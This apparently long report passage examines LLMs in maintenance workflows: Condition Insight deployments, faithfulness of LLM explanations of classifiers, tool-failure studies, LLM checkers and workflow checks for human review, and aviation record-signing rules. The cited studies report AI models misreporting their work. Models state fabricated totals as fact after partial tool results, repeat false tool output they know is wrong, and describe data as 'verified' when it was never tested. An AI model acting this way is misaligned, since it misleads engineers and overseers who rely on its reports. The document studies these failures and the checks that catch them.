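O'Donncha and colleagues describe two deployments. In the first, customers had early access to Condition Insight inside their maintenance software. Its summaries were advisory and triggered no automatic action. The second covered about 1,500 assets of 16 classes at 14 sites, with very different sensors, maintenance histories and coding habits.

A substantial portion of those assets received the label "not enough data", though the paper does not give the number. Abstaining in this way is better than writing a confident summary based on two vague work orders, but it is only safe if somebody follows up on the assets with that label. An asset may have few records because it is new and sound or because nobody has inspected it for years, and a busy team working through the "needs attention" list may never get to such an asset.

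The proportions of the three labels were similar across sites, which the researchers take as a sign that their thresholds do not depend on local conditions. But sites with older or more heavily used equipment should have more assets that need attention, so the similarity could also mean that the thresholds are not very sensitive.

Practitioners sometimes overrode the system, mostly because they had local knowledge or knew of planned changes that were not in the records. For example, an engineer might disregard a warning about a pump that the site is about to replace. The paper gives no override rate. A low rate would be hard to interpret, because people tend to accept a machine's advice and can only correct the errors they notice.

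The claimed time saving is large. Practitioners estimated that reviewing one asset by hand takes 5 minutes in the maintenance system, 10 in the building management system and 10 to 15 in other tools. That adds up to 25 to 30 minutes, though O'Donncha and colleagues give the total as roughly 20 to 30. Condition Insight produces a summary in 15 to 30 seconds. Reviewing 1,500 assets by hand at 25 minutes each would take 625 hours, while Condition Insight would need at most 12.5 hours of computing to summarise them.

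These estimates come from discussions, and nobody timed the work. They also compare a finished human review with a summary that a person still has to check. Checking the 1,500 assets at 10 minutes each would take 250 hours, and an engineer who went back to the original records would use up much of the time the system is meant to save. The more realistic benefit is wider coverage, because staff now regularly review only a small fraction of assets, and a brief look at a summary may well be better than no review.

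The paper gives no figures for failures avoided, breakdowns missed or unnecessary repairs, so it does not show whether the advice improved maintenance. IBM could begin to find out by running the system on only the records that existed on a chosen date in an earlier year. It could then count how many of the assets that broke down in the following six months had been labelled "needs attention", "normal" or "not enough data".

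### When advice becomes a work order

IBM now sells the system as part of Maximo, its maintenance software. It released the supporting AI component on 24 December 2025, according to a release note (IBM, 2025), and Reliabilityweb's *Introducing Maximo Application Suite 9.2* presents Condition Insight as one of that version's most important advances. IBM's *Maximo AI Service* documentation describes asset insights as a preview feature for customers who run the software themselves, to be used outside production. It also states that the service can process only English text, which would rule out the Hindi remarks at a plant like Raj's.

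In its product announcement, IBM says that Maximo's AI will "soon" create or update work orders with minimal user intervention. The evidence from the two deployments does not cover this use, because in both a person decided whether to act on the summary.

Automatic work orders would also affect the evidence. Suppose the LLM wrongly attributes a leak to a misaligned shaft and the software opens a work order to "correct shaft misalignment". The next packet would include that work order, which would appear to both the LLM and the judge to confirm the mistake. IBM could prevent this by marking LLM-written work orders and leaving them out of the packet until a technician inspects the equipment and confirms the fault.

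## When an LLM explains a small model's prediction

Condition Insight's LLM describes the state of an asset. An LLM planner may also have to explain a module's output, for instance when an engineer asks why the module filed a report under "leak". Engineers can often find the answer directly in a small module's rules or weights, but they lose that advantage if they read only the LLM's explanation and it is wrong.

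### What a module can show

A rule is the easiest module to explain, because the explanation is the rule that fired and the words that matched it. Plant Memory stores the method and the words with every fact.

A linear classifier is nearly as readable. It learns a weight for each word and adds up the weights of the words in a record. Suppose a module sorts brake reports into "leak" and "wear", and a mechanic writes "Brake worn, fluid on tyre". With invented weights, the score builds up like this:

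| Part of the score | Contribution to "leak" |
| --- | --- |
| Starting value | −0.5 |
| brake | +0.2 |
| worn | −0.9 |
| fluid | +1.8 |
| on | 0.0 |
| tyre | +0.4 |
| Total | +1.0 |

A total above zero means "leak". The formula 1/(1 + e^(−total)) turns the total into a probability, here 73%. "Worn" has a negative weight because most of the training reports that contained it were labelled "wear". The linear classifier for the FAA's service difficulty reports works similarly, but has separate weights for each code.

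A neural network has no table showing how much each word mattered to a prediction, so engineers have to estimate it. These estimates are called attribution scores. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022) describes a simple method, leave-one-out, which deletes a word, runs the network again and records the change in probability. SHAP, the most widely used method, averages a word's effect over all combinations of the other words.

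### A true explanation and a false one

An LLM could give this explanation of the brake prediction, which matches the table: "The module predicted 'leak' mainly because of the word 'fluid'. The word 'worn' pointed towards 'wear' but had less weight."

The LLM could also write, "The module chose 'leak' because the brake is worn, and worn seals let fluid escape onto the tyre." This misdescribes the module, because "worn" lowered the score for "leak". Without that word, the probability of "leak" would have been 87%. The explanation is still reasonable engineering and may be true of the brake, so an engineer might believe it and expect the module to be good at finding leaks from worn brakes, although it is more likely to miss them.

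The first explanation is faithful and the second is only plausible. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) applies this distinction to legal texts. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers a practical test. A faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs.

LLMs make this kind of mistake even when the prompt contains the correct scores. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five LLMs explain 400 unfavourable decisions by small classifiers about loans, jobs and education. Each prompt contained the three most important features and their SHAP scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the right direction of influence for 98.6% of the features it described, and GPT-4o-mini for 71.2%. In 86% of the errors, the LLM presented something that had counted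 in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. For example, one classifier treated one to five years' work experience as favourable, but GPT-4o-mini called it unfavourable in 37 of 39 cases, apparently by applying the assumption that longer experience is better.

A program can catch many of these errors. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) had an LLM extract the rank, direction and value that an explanation gave for each feature. Code compared these with the SHAP table, and the LLM then revised the text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, explanations containing an error fell from 30 in 100 to 3 in 100. When they added a reviewer to make the text flow better, the order of importance became less accurate on four of the five datasets.

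*Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) adds a check that the contributions in the explanation, plus any remainder, sum to the prediction. For the brake report, the system could show the words with their weights and leave out the LLM. *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026) points out that machine shops may lack the expertise to turn a SHAP plot into a decision about replacing a tool, but a list of five words is much easier to read.

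### When attribution scores mislead

Checking an explanation against SHAP scores is only useful if the scores describe the network properly. Suppose a network gives these invented probabilities for the text "no leak" and for versions with words deleted:

| Words left in the text | Probability of "leak" |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.2 |
| leak | 0.9 |
| no | 0.2 |
| no leak | 0.1 |

Adding "leak" to an empty text raises the predicted probability of a leak by 0.7, while adding it after "no" lowers it by 0.1. SHAP averages the two changes, which gives "leak" a score of +0.3, and the same method gives "no" a score of −0.4. The scores add up to −0.1, as they should, because that is the difference in probability between the full text and the empty one. An LLM could accurately report that "leak" counted towards a leak and still mislead the engineer about this record, because deleting "leak" would raise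 the probability from 0.1 to 0.2. Leave-one-out measures the effect of that deletion and gives the word a score of −0.1.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this is a general problem. For reasonably complex models, including ordinary neural networks, SHAP and similar methods can be no better than random guessing at showing how changing one input would affect the output. The proof covers inputs that can take many values. A word is either present or absent, but the "no leak" example shows that the same mistake can happen with words. Linear models are an exception, which is a good reason to prefer one if it is accurate enough.

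Using several attribution methods does not solve the problem. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median correlation between two methods' rankings for the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that each method depends on assumptions, such as what it means for a word to be absent, and that it usually makes little sense to ask which method is correct. Agreement between methods can also be misleading. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested three methods on features inside a language model. The methods agreed fairly well with one another but poorly with the effects of changing those features.

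The best reply to this objection is that nobody has to rely on the scores. If an LLM attributes the module's choice of "leak" to the word "worn", a program can test this by deleting the word and running the module again. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend running the model repeatedly, once the user has decided exactly what they want to know.

### Testing an LLM's claims against the model

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called FAX that includes such tests (XAI stands for explainable AI). An LLM chooses explanation tools, runs them and drafts an answer. It then splits the draft into claims about the model being explained and notes whether each is based on a direct run of that model, on a less reliable tool such as SHAP, or on the LLM's general knowledge.

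For each claim that lacks direct support, the LLM plans up to three tests. Each test changes the input in a way that should have a particular effect if the claim is true, and the software runs the small model on the changed input. The final answer keeps claims that passed, removes or rewrites those that failed, and either leaves out unresolved claims or marks them as uncertain. In the brake example, deleting "worn" raises the probability of "leak" from 73% to 87%, so the false explanation would fail.

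Kim and colleagues tested FAX on three models they trained to play Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. They trained one to look for diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters. Two models can take the same action for different reasons, so knowing the game is not enough to explain a move. The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a model, a game state and a question, such as why the model is collecting wood or whether it would act differently with an empty inventory.

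The faithfulness score measures how well an explanation predicts the player's behaviour. An LLM evaluator reads the explanation and writes five predictions of what the player would do if the game state were different. The software makes each change, runs the player and calculates the share of correct predictions.

| Source of the explanation | Faithfulness | Fluency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw output of the explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
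| LLM without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| LLM with tools, no verification | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| LLM that rereads and revises its draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| FAX, with verification | 0.46 | 0.97 |

Asking the LLM to reconsider its draft barely improved the score, but testing the draft's claims more than doubled it. For "why" questions, testing raised the score from 0.13 to 0.54. The explanations were almost equally fluent with and without verification, so a reader could not have told from the writing which ones to trust.

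FAX may have had some advantage in this test, because it checks claims by changing the game state, and the evaluator does the same. If an explanation mentions the result of one change, the result of a similar change is easy to predict. Kim and colleagues reduced the credit for copied changes in a separate test on tables of data, but describe no such correction for the game. More than half of the predictions based on FAX's explanations were still wrong, though the evaluator may have caused some of those errors. Verification also increased the number of tokens per question from about 14,900 to 38,700.

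The test on tables, which covered diabetes, loans and reoffending, is closer to maintenance. FAX scored 0.70, about the same as without verification (0.71). An LLM with no access to the model scored 0.74. Guessing would score about 0.5. The LLM probably did well because the models had learned patterns that are common knowledge, such as the link between glucose and diabetes. When the researchers removed the most important feature and retrained the models, FAX scored 0.71. The score of the LLM without access fell to 0.60 in the results table, but the text gives 0.68.

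An LLM could similarly guess that "fluid" suggests a leak without any information about the module. Its explanations would then look faithful until the module had learned something odd, which is when an engineer most needs a correct explanation. *DISSOLVR* (2026), a paper on a system for predicting whether substances dissolve, uses a simple test for this. It replaces the trained model with a random one and has the LLM explain both. The explanations differed greatly, so the LLM was using the model's evidence, though this does not prove that it described the evidence correctly.

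### Rerunning a module on a work order

A small text module suits such tests because it runs quickly and its input is easy to edit. Testing the deletion of every word and every pair of words in a 12-word record takes only 78 extra runs.

Deleting words in pairs matters because either word alone can be enough to produce the same label. If a module labels "Brake leaking fluid" as a leak, deleting either "leaking" or "fluid" may leave the label unchanged. A test that deleted one word at a time would then suggest that neither mattered. Comparing probabilities instead of labels helps, unless the module remains almost certain after each deletion.

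Deleting a word can also produce text unlike anything in the training records, and the module's output on such text may not show much about how it handles ordinary reports. Replacing "worn" with "serviceable" gives a more natural sentence but also changes the meaning, so the result no longer isolates the effect of one word.

These tests apply only to claims about the module. Rerunning the module cannot show whether the brake seal is worn. That requires evidence from an inspection or from records such as those in IBM's evidence packets.

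### Crash severity in New York

*RaX-Crash* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between small predictive models and language models. The system predicts whether a traffic collision in New York City caused no injury, an injury or a death. Its inputs are mainly structured data, such as the time, location, vehicle types, people's ages and seat belt use. The researchers trained the predictive models on 20,000 collisions and tested them on the next 5,000.

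| Model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | 78.3% |
| Random forest (also decision trees) | 77.9% |
| Logistic regression (linear) | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 59.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, small version | 49.6% |

XGBoost processed more than 50,000 collisions per second on an ordinary processor, while the language models processed tens per second when they also wrote short explanations. XGBoost was therefore at least 500 times faster, although Zhu and colleagues elsewhere in the paper report a difference of 10 to 100 times. Because of this difference, they used XGBoost for the predictions and kept the language models for short narratives about selected cases, such as high-risk collisions.

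The accuracy comparison favours the tree models, because the language models received only a summary of the main features and no training on the task. It also shows little about large LLMs or about reading text. XGBoost did poorly on fatal collisions, the most serious class. It identified 7.7% of them, probably 2 out of 26, and none without extra weight on rare classes.

The language model writes its narrative from a description of the collision and XGBoost's probabilities, without the SHAP scores, so it has to guess why XGBoost made its prediction. Llama's narratives mentioned 67% of the top three features by SHAP score, and 57% of the factors they mentioned were among those three. Some of this overlap must come from general knowledge, since anyone explaining a severe crash might mention darkness or missing seat belts. The percentages also don't reflect whether a narrative got the direction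 of an effect right, so one that claimed seat belts had increased the predicted severity could still get credit for mentioning them.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Flight Safety Events?*, use a similar arrangement for hard landings. They put a small model's prediction from flight-recorder data into the prompt of an LLM, which classifies the landing and explains its causes. Its output may help with pilot training, but it does not explain the small model.

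### What remains untested on maintenance text

The nearest maintenance example uses machine signals. In *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026), small models diagnose faults in rotating machinery and pass the LLM the fault, a confidence score and supporting measurements, such as how well a vibration frequency matches the fault. This is better material than RaX-Crash's language models receive. The LLM writes the report but is not allowed to change the diagnosis.

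There is less evidence for text. *Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Models to Classify Phase of Flight* (2025) leaves the explanation of its aviation-report classifiers to future research. Ihshaish and colleagues masked words that named the outcome in GE's repair records. This showed how much the classifier relied on those words overall but did not explain individual predictions. No published study seems to have had an LLM explain a maintenance-text classifier and then tested the LLM's claims by rerunning the classifier.

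It is also unclear whether such explanations would help engineers make better decisions. *NEURON* (2026) reports that LLM narratives about clinical predictions covered 94% of the total SHAP weight and were much easier to interpret than the raw scores. But *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), which used LLMs as readers, found that well-written narratives about energy forecasts did not improve the readers' accuracy on any of five tasks. In one task, the narratives made readers less likely to notice that a forecast was unreliable. People might respond differently.

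The FAA's public reports would be suitable for testing both questions. With a linear classifier, the true contribution of every word is known, so a program could score an LLM's explanations without relying on SHAP. The classifier in the earlier study chose the wrong code for about half of the reports, so engineers would have plenty of mistakes to catch. Researchers could give one group the code alone, another the code with word weights and a third the code with the LLM's explanation, and compare how many wrong codes each group accepted.

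## What happens when a module or tool call fails

An explanation describes how a module reached its answer, but sometimes the module gives no answer, or the planner passes on a different one. Such a failure is loud if something signals it, such as a timeout, an error message or output that does not fit the required format. It is silent if the output looks normal, as a plausible wrong label or an out-of-date parts list does. The fault can lie with the module or with the planner. The work order for the fire-water pump could go wrong in all of these ways:

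| Source of the fault | Loud failure | Silent failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Module or tool | The asset register does not respond | The register returns another pump's parts list |
| Planner | It calls a module that does not exist | It picks the module for electric motors, or writes "mechanical seal" after the module returned "gland packing" |

When a module or tool call fails with a visible error, ordinary software can nearly always detect the failure and send the record to a person. A failure without a visible error gets through unless the planner, a check or a reviewer detects it.

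### Whether LLMs notice a bad result

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, had six models carry out 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, and made one tool call go wrong in each faulty run. When the tool returned an error message, the models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs. When it returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number changed by 20% to 60%, they did so in 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs in which the call had worked, so some of the 58.8% probably reflects a general tendency to report problems.

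Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their counterparts. They changed their next step more often but recovered no more often. Telling two of the models to check every tool result made no measurable difference. All six models are much less capable than those of late 2026.

Incomplete results are especially risky. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four models in 2,100 runs with faults in file, database and web tools. The models stated a wrong answer as fact in 38.3% of runs when a tool returned only part of the data, compared with 15.3% when it denied access. In the remaining denied-access runs, they mostly gave no answer. One model added up half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. A search that found only one of the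 pump's two earlier leaks could hide the pattern in the same way.

Models with similar success rates can differ in how often they state wrong answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly in 62.9% of runs and DeepSeek-V4 in 67.6%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 stated wrong answers in 19.0% of runs, compared with 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4.

Kaynar and colleagues then added a stronger LLM to supervise the steps, and code to check the final answer. The code rejected an answer if none of its main values appeared in any tool output, and it recalculated totals from the retrieved rows. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and wrong answers stated as fact fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. An earlier version asked the LLM to judge whether the answer was made up, and this check rejected 39 correct answers along with 46 wrong ones.

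The code compares the answer only with what the tools returned, so if they returned half the rows, it would presumably accept a correct sum of that half. To catch this, the search tool would need to report how many records it found, and a program would need to compare that number with how many arrived. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) describes a similar error that range checks miss, in which a plausible value belongs to the wrong entity. If the register returns another pump's parts list, for example, every item on it is still a real part. The register should therefore return the asset number with the list, and a deterministic check should compare that number with the one on the work order.

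### Realistic faults in MCP tools

In both experiments, the researchers chose the faults themselves. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) instead based the faults in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* on problems that developers had reported. They collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source projects that offer tools through MCP. GPT-4o classed 14,829 of the threads as reports of failures. The researchers dropped those where the type or duration of the failure was unclear, leaving 13,824.

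| Reported failure | Share | How the software imitates it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error message | 71.2% | Returns an error instead of a result |
| Incorrect output | 13.7% | Replaces about a third of the words |
| No response | 8.2% | Never answers |
| Invalid output | 4.0% | Returns the wrong type of data |
| Late response | 1.5% | Waits 30 seconds |
| Minor mistake | 1.4% | Changes a character in about 8% of the words |

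Each of the six failures can be permanent, intermittent or limited to a single call, which gives 18 rules. The chance of drawing a rule equals its share of the threads. A permanent error message accounts for 9,075 of the 13,824 threads, or 65.6%. Permanent failures make up 91.3% of all threads, partly because people are less likely to report a problem that goes away by itself. The profile therefore works as a stress test and does not show how often tools fail in service. It also contains few subtle errors, since text with a third of its words replaced looks much stranger than one plausible wrong label.

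The fault-injection software sits between the agent and its tools. It draws a fault rule at the first call and, if the rule is permanent, applies it to every later call. The team ran 25 tasks, three times each, with two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and three agent systems: the planning loop from the MCP-Bench benchmark, OpenAI's Agents SDK and LangChain. With faults, the average task completion score given by an LLM judge fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, a loss of 60%. In 12.2% of the runs no fault occurred, often because the model never called a tool. Excluding those runs, the loss was 67%.

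Under faults, the larger model kept about the same share of its score as the smaller one, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest difference either way. It also finished fewer runs, 91.1% against 95.6%, but about half of that gap existed without faults. Iannillo and colleagues suggest that size may not have helped because the larger model encountered more faults per run (4.6 against 3.9), retried failed tools for slightly longer, and wrote longer outputs into the same limited context. Nearly all of its unfinished runs timed out.

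A more basic reason may be that no model, however capable, can get data from a tool that is permanently unavailable. The right response is often to report that the tool is unavailable, but the scoring gave little credit for that. One agent reported that it could not use the map search, offered another approach and scored 0 on every measure. Another converted units from memory without calling the tool and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. In a maintenance system, reporting the failure would be correct and converting from memory would be a serious fault, so the 60% loss is a better measure of unfinished work than of danger.

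The choice of agent system may matter more than model size, although the evidence is weak. LangChain lost the least. After a failed call, the MCP-Bench loop switched to another tool 68% of the time, while the other two systems most often stopped calling tools and wrote an answer. Both responses are risky with work orders. A planner that switches tools could send the pump's record to a module that nobody has tested on pumps, and one that stops calling tools could fill in the missing code itself. Fixed rules could instead allow one retry and then pass the record to a person.

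The 25 tasks covered subjects such as unit conversion, national parks and game trends, and none involved maintenance text. The loss ranged from 19% to 97% across tasks. A maintenance team would have to inject faults into its own workflow to learn how much it would lose.

### When the planner overrules a module or trusts it too much

Even when every call works, the planner may ignore the result. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, studied small open models that solve maths problems by writing and running code. In 40% to 60% of the wrong answers, the model's reasoning contradicted the result of its code, and in over half of those cases its final answer followed the reasoning. In one example, the code returned the correct answer, 17, but the model answered 18. Correct results that the model ignored accounted for at least 15% of the errors in every combination of model and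 problem set.

Planners also accept wrong results. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the output of three tools in believable ways and counted how often 14 models repeated the false content in their answers. The last column covers only questions the model had answered correctly without the tool.

| Tool | False content accepted | Accepted despite knowing the answer |
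| --- | --- | --- |
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| LLM that summarises documents | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Program that runs code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, still accepted about half of the false search results in a smaller test. Some models wrote the correct value in their reasoning and then gave the user the false one without a warning. Instructions to verify results reduced acceptance of false results from all three tools and lowered accuracy only slightly when the results were right. Kraishan's one-line instruction had no such effect, so the wording or the task probably matters.

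The summarising LLM is the closest of the three to a specialised module, because the planner received its output without the source text. A maintenance planner can also read the work order, so it is more likely to detect a label that does not fit.

Letting the planner overrule a module's label improves accuracy only if the planner is right more often than the module when the two disagree, and a team has to measure that on labelled records. When Raj let an LLM overrule the rules in Plant Memory, accuracy on diagnostic questions fell. Without such a measurement, the planner should only be allowed to flag a label for a further check or a review.

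The planner should not retype module outputs. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) describes a simulation that calculated the correct pH and reported it as 2.751. The agent read 2.75065 in another file, cut off the last digits and chose the wrong answer. Software that copies a module's answer straight into the record avoids this.

A planner can also report more than a tool has tested. In a case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash reported that timestamps were verified and consistent, although the tool it had called did not test whether the data were spatially plausible. A maintenance planner would make the same mistake if it described a failure code as "verified" when the code had only passed a format check.

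### How errors add up over five steps

Suppose a work order passes through five steps, each right 97% of the time, with independent errors. The chance that all five are right is 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.859, so about 141 of every 1,000 work orders would contain at least one error.

Now suppose a checker after each step catches 80% of the errors and somebody corrects every error it catches. The error rate per step falls from 3% to 0.6%, so the share of records that pass all five steps without an error is 0.994⁵, or about 97%. About 30 of the 1,000 records still contain an error.

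The checker also raises false alarms. If it flags 5% of correct outputs, the chance of a false alarm at each step is 0.97 × 0.05 = 0.0485. Over five steps, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9515⁵ = 0.220, or about 220 of the 1,000 records. Some records would have more than one, so reviewers would get about 240 false alarms along with 120 real errors, and after a few weeks they might start dismissing both. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the checker would wrongly flag only about 48 records.

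Few experiments report the false-alarm rate. *When Tools Lie* (2026) gives 3.2% for models that had to reflect on every tool result and 0% for those that could choose whether to check. There were only 31 problems, so 3.2% is one false alarm. The calculation also assumes that reviewers leave correct outputs alone. If the planner revises everything the checker flags, some false alarms will become new errors.

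### Errors that the planner and the checker share

The 97.0% figure assumes that the checker is equally likely to catch any error. This is doubtful if the same LLM both plans the work and checks it. An LLM that takes "RTS" to mean "return to stores" instead of "returned to service" will probably accept that reading when it checks the record.

Suppose a third of the errors are of this kind and the checker catches none of them, while it still catches 80% of the others. It then catches 53% of all errors, and the number of records with at least one error rises from 30 to 68 per 1,000. The log shows all 68 as approved by the checker.

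As with LLM judges, asking the same LLM several times may help very little, and a different model may still share some of its errors. A lookup in the asset register works differently, so it is more likely to catch an LLM's misreading, though it fails if the register is wrong.

Fault injection can make a checker look better than it is. If engineers test the checker by swapping labels at random, it may well catch 80% of the swaps, because most of them are not mistakes the LLM would make. Engineers should also test it on the workflow's real errors, found in a random sample of records that includes some the checker approved.

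Errors at different steps may not be independent. If a few badly written records cause most of the errors at every step, more records will be fully right than the 85.9% expected if errors were independent. But one wrong answer can also cause others. A module that was right 97% of the time on correct inputs may do much worse after an earlier step has named the wrong pump.

### Where to put expensive checks

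Deterministic checks are fast and inexpensive enough to run after every step, but LLM checks may not be. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) found that one LLM check could cost up to 53.2 times as much as the step it checked and take up to 28.9 times as long. Some checks also lowered accuracy.

Sherlock tested which steps most need a check by damaging one step at a time in over 100 workflows that an LLM had planned for reasoning, maths and coding tasks, then measuring how much the final accuracy fell. Faults in the last step did the most harm, because no later step could correct them. Faults in the first step did the next most, since a misunderstood instruction affects everything after it. Among the steps in between, those that combined many inputs were the most sensitive. Sherlock adds checks in that order until it reaches a set limit, which worked better than spacing them evenly or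 placing them at random. The whole system, which also picks a type of check for each step, raised accuracy by 18.3% on average compared with no checks.

For the fire-water pump, this order would put the first LLM check on the note to the engineer and the next on the opening plan. But Ro and colleagues counted only the final answer, and a maintenance database also keeps the codes from intermediate steps. A wrong component code can mislead a later search even if the note is right. A maintenance team should measure the harm to every field it stores and give more weight to a missed crack than to a misspelt action.

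Sherlock saves time by starting later steps before a check has finished. If the check changes the output, Sherlock may discard the later work and start again. For instructions and tool use, it keeps that work when the old and new outputs share enough words in the same order. This would be risky for maintenance text, because "crack found" and "no crack found" score 0.8 out of 1 on its similarity measure. A maintenance system could still work ahead, but it should compare coded fields exactly and release nothing until the checks are complete.

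### Testing the workflow before it runs

Engineers can find some faults without processing any records. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads a workflow's code and builds a graph with a node for each step and an arrow for each permitted transition. It then searches the graph for faults such as steps that lead nowhere and loops without an exit.

One optional test determines whether a record can reach a sensitive step without human review. Suppose the pump workflow runs from the modules to the checks, then to the engineer and then to release. A developer later adds a shortcut from the checks to release for high-confidence records. The tool deletes the engineer's node and searches from the start. The search still reaches release, so the tool reports the shortcut as a path without review. Ordinary testing would miss this path if no test record scored high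 enough to take it.

Agentproof found structural faults in five of 18 workflows and found that ten had no human step. The researchers wrote the workflows and put deliberate faults in some of them, so these numbers do not show how common such faults are in real systems. Agentproof takes about a tenth of a second to check a graph of 5,000 steps, so it could also check each plan that an LLM planner composes before the plan runs.

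A passing result depends on how the graph represents the human step. Agentproof supports four frameworks. For one of them, LangGraph, it looks for "human" in the step's name, so it would not recognise a step called "engineer sign-off". The path test can also pass when the engineer has not approved the final record. If the workflow releases a record because the engineer has not responded within 24 hours, the path still runs through the engineer's node, so the test passes. It also passes if an LLM rewrites the record after the engineer has approved it. Agentproof can test separate rules about the order of steps, but someone has to think of those rules and write them.

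In *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 783 reported workflow bugs and found that only about a quarter were visible from how the steps were connected. The rest depended on what the steps do. For example, two modules may write to the same field at once, so that one answer silently overwrites the other. Their tool, APSIS, analyses both the connections and the steps' behaviour. On a set of 135 buggy workflows and their corrected versions, it found 84% of the bugs, and 91% of its warnings were correct.

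Developers may need to add such tests themselves. Flandre, Nwala and Giabbanelli (2026), in *Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks*, compared what ten agent platforms check before a workflow runs. No platform checked all three of data formats, the behaviour of steps and the coordination between agents, and four checked none of them. Flandre and colleagues propose 12 design rules. They want to prevent flaws such as a system penalising a user because of a single raw observation instead of the combined evidence. The maintenance equivalent would be a workflow that orders a new seal as soon as one module returns "mechanical seal", before the register has ruled that part out.

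These methods test how a record moves through the workflow, not whether any step interprets the text correctly. A workflow can pass every test and still classify "no crk fnd" (no crack found) as a crack, or a real crack as wear. The proof shows that the record reaches the engineer's step before release, but not that the engineer compares the code with the mechanic's words.

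## Who answers for an aircraft maintenance record

A workflow can guarantee that a record reaches an engineer before release, but aviation law determines who may sign it and what the signature means. The provisions on signing don't mention AI, so a company that uses AI to draft or read maintenance records has to fit that use into rules written for mechanics.

### What a US signature approves

The main US rule is section 43.9 of Title 14 of the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), *Content, form, and disposition of maintenance, preventive maintenance, rebuilding, and alteration records*. Anyone who maintains an aircraft or one of its parts must make an entry that describes the work, or refers to acceptable data, and gives the completion date. If someone else approves the work, the entry must also name the person who did it. When the work is satisfactory, the approver adds their signature,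 certificate number and kind of certificate. That signature approves the return to service "only for the work performed", so a mechanic who signs for a new brake line has not approved the rest of the aircraft.

The eCFR's *Approval for return to service after maintenance, preventive maintenance, rebuilding, or alteration* (section 43.5) forbids anyone to approve an aircraft for return to service before the maintenance record entry has been made. Section 43.7 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, Rebuilding, and Alteration* (2024) lists who may give this approval, including certificated mechanics, repair stations, manufacturers and air carriers, each within limits. For many inspections, a separate rule applies. The eCFR's *Content, form, and disposition of records for inspections* requires an entry whether the inspector approves or disapproves the aircraft.

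Repair stations, the workshops that the FAA certifies, must also follow Part 145. The eCFR's *§ 145.219 Recordkeeping* requires them to keep records in English that demonstrate compliance with Part 43, and to give the owner or operator a copy of the maintenance release. They must retain the records for at least two years after approving the return to service, and let the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board inspect them. After that, a repair station may generally destroy its own copies unless it has another duty to keep them, as the Aviation Suppliers Association explains in *Two-Year Record Retention Requirement for Repair Stations* (2016).

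The retention rule does not mention logs from software that reads the records. A repair station could therefore keep every signed entry and still delete the log showing how an LLM summarised those entries. The FAA publishes advice on general aviation record-keeping, *AC 43-9D*, but describes it as one acceptable means of compliance that is not legally binding in its own right.

### The European release certificate

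Part-145, an annex to Regulation (EU) No 1321/2014, contains the EU rules for maintenance organisations. Under the rule quoted in Sassofia's worksheet for auditors, *EASA Part 145 Certification of Maintenance Audit* (2021), "appropriately authorised certifying staff" issue a certificate of release to service on behalf of the organisation. The UK still has a version of this rule. The UK CAA's *145.A.50 Certification of maintenance* requires the organisation to verify, before the certificate is issued, that it has carried out all the ordered maintenance properly and that there is no non-compliance known to endanger flight safety. If staff find new defects or incomplete work orders during the maintenance, they must tell the aircraft's operator.

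The person who certifies the maintenance may work for a subcontractor. According to *Part-145*, a page of answers from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the maintenance organisation must first assess that person's competence and authorise them. The certificate is still issued under the maintenance organisation's approval.

According to Sofema Online's *Concerning Maintenance Records I.A.W. EASA Part 145.A.55*, the organisation must also keep all records needed to prove that it met the requirements for the release, including any subcontractor's release documents.

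| | US repair station | EU maintenance organisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who signs | Someone authorised to approve the return to service | Certifying staff authorised by the organisation |
| What the signature certifies | Approval for the work performed | Proper completion of the ordered work, with no known danger to flight safety |
| Minimum retention | 2 years | 3 years |
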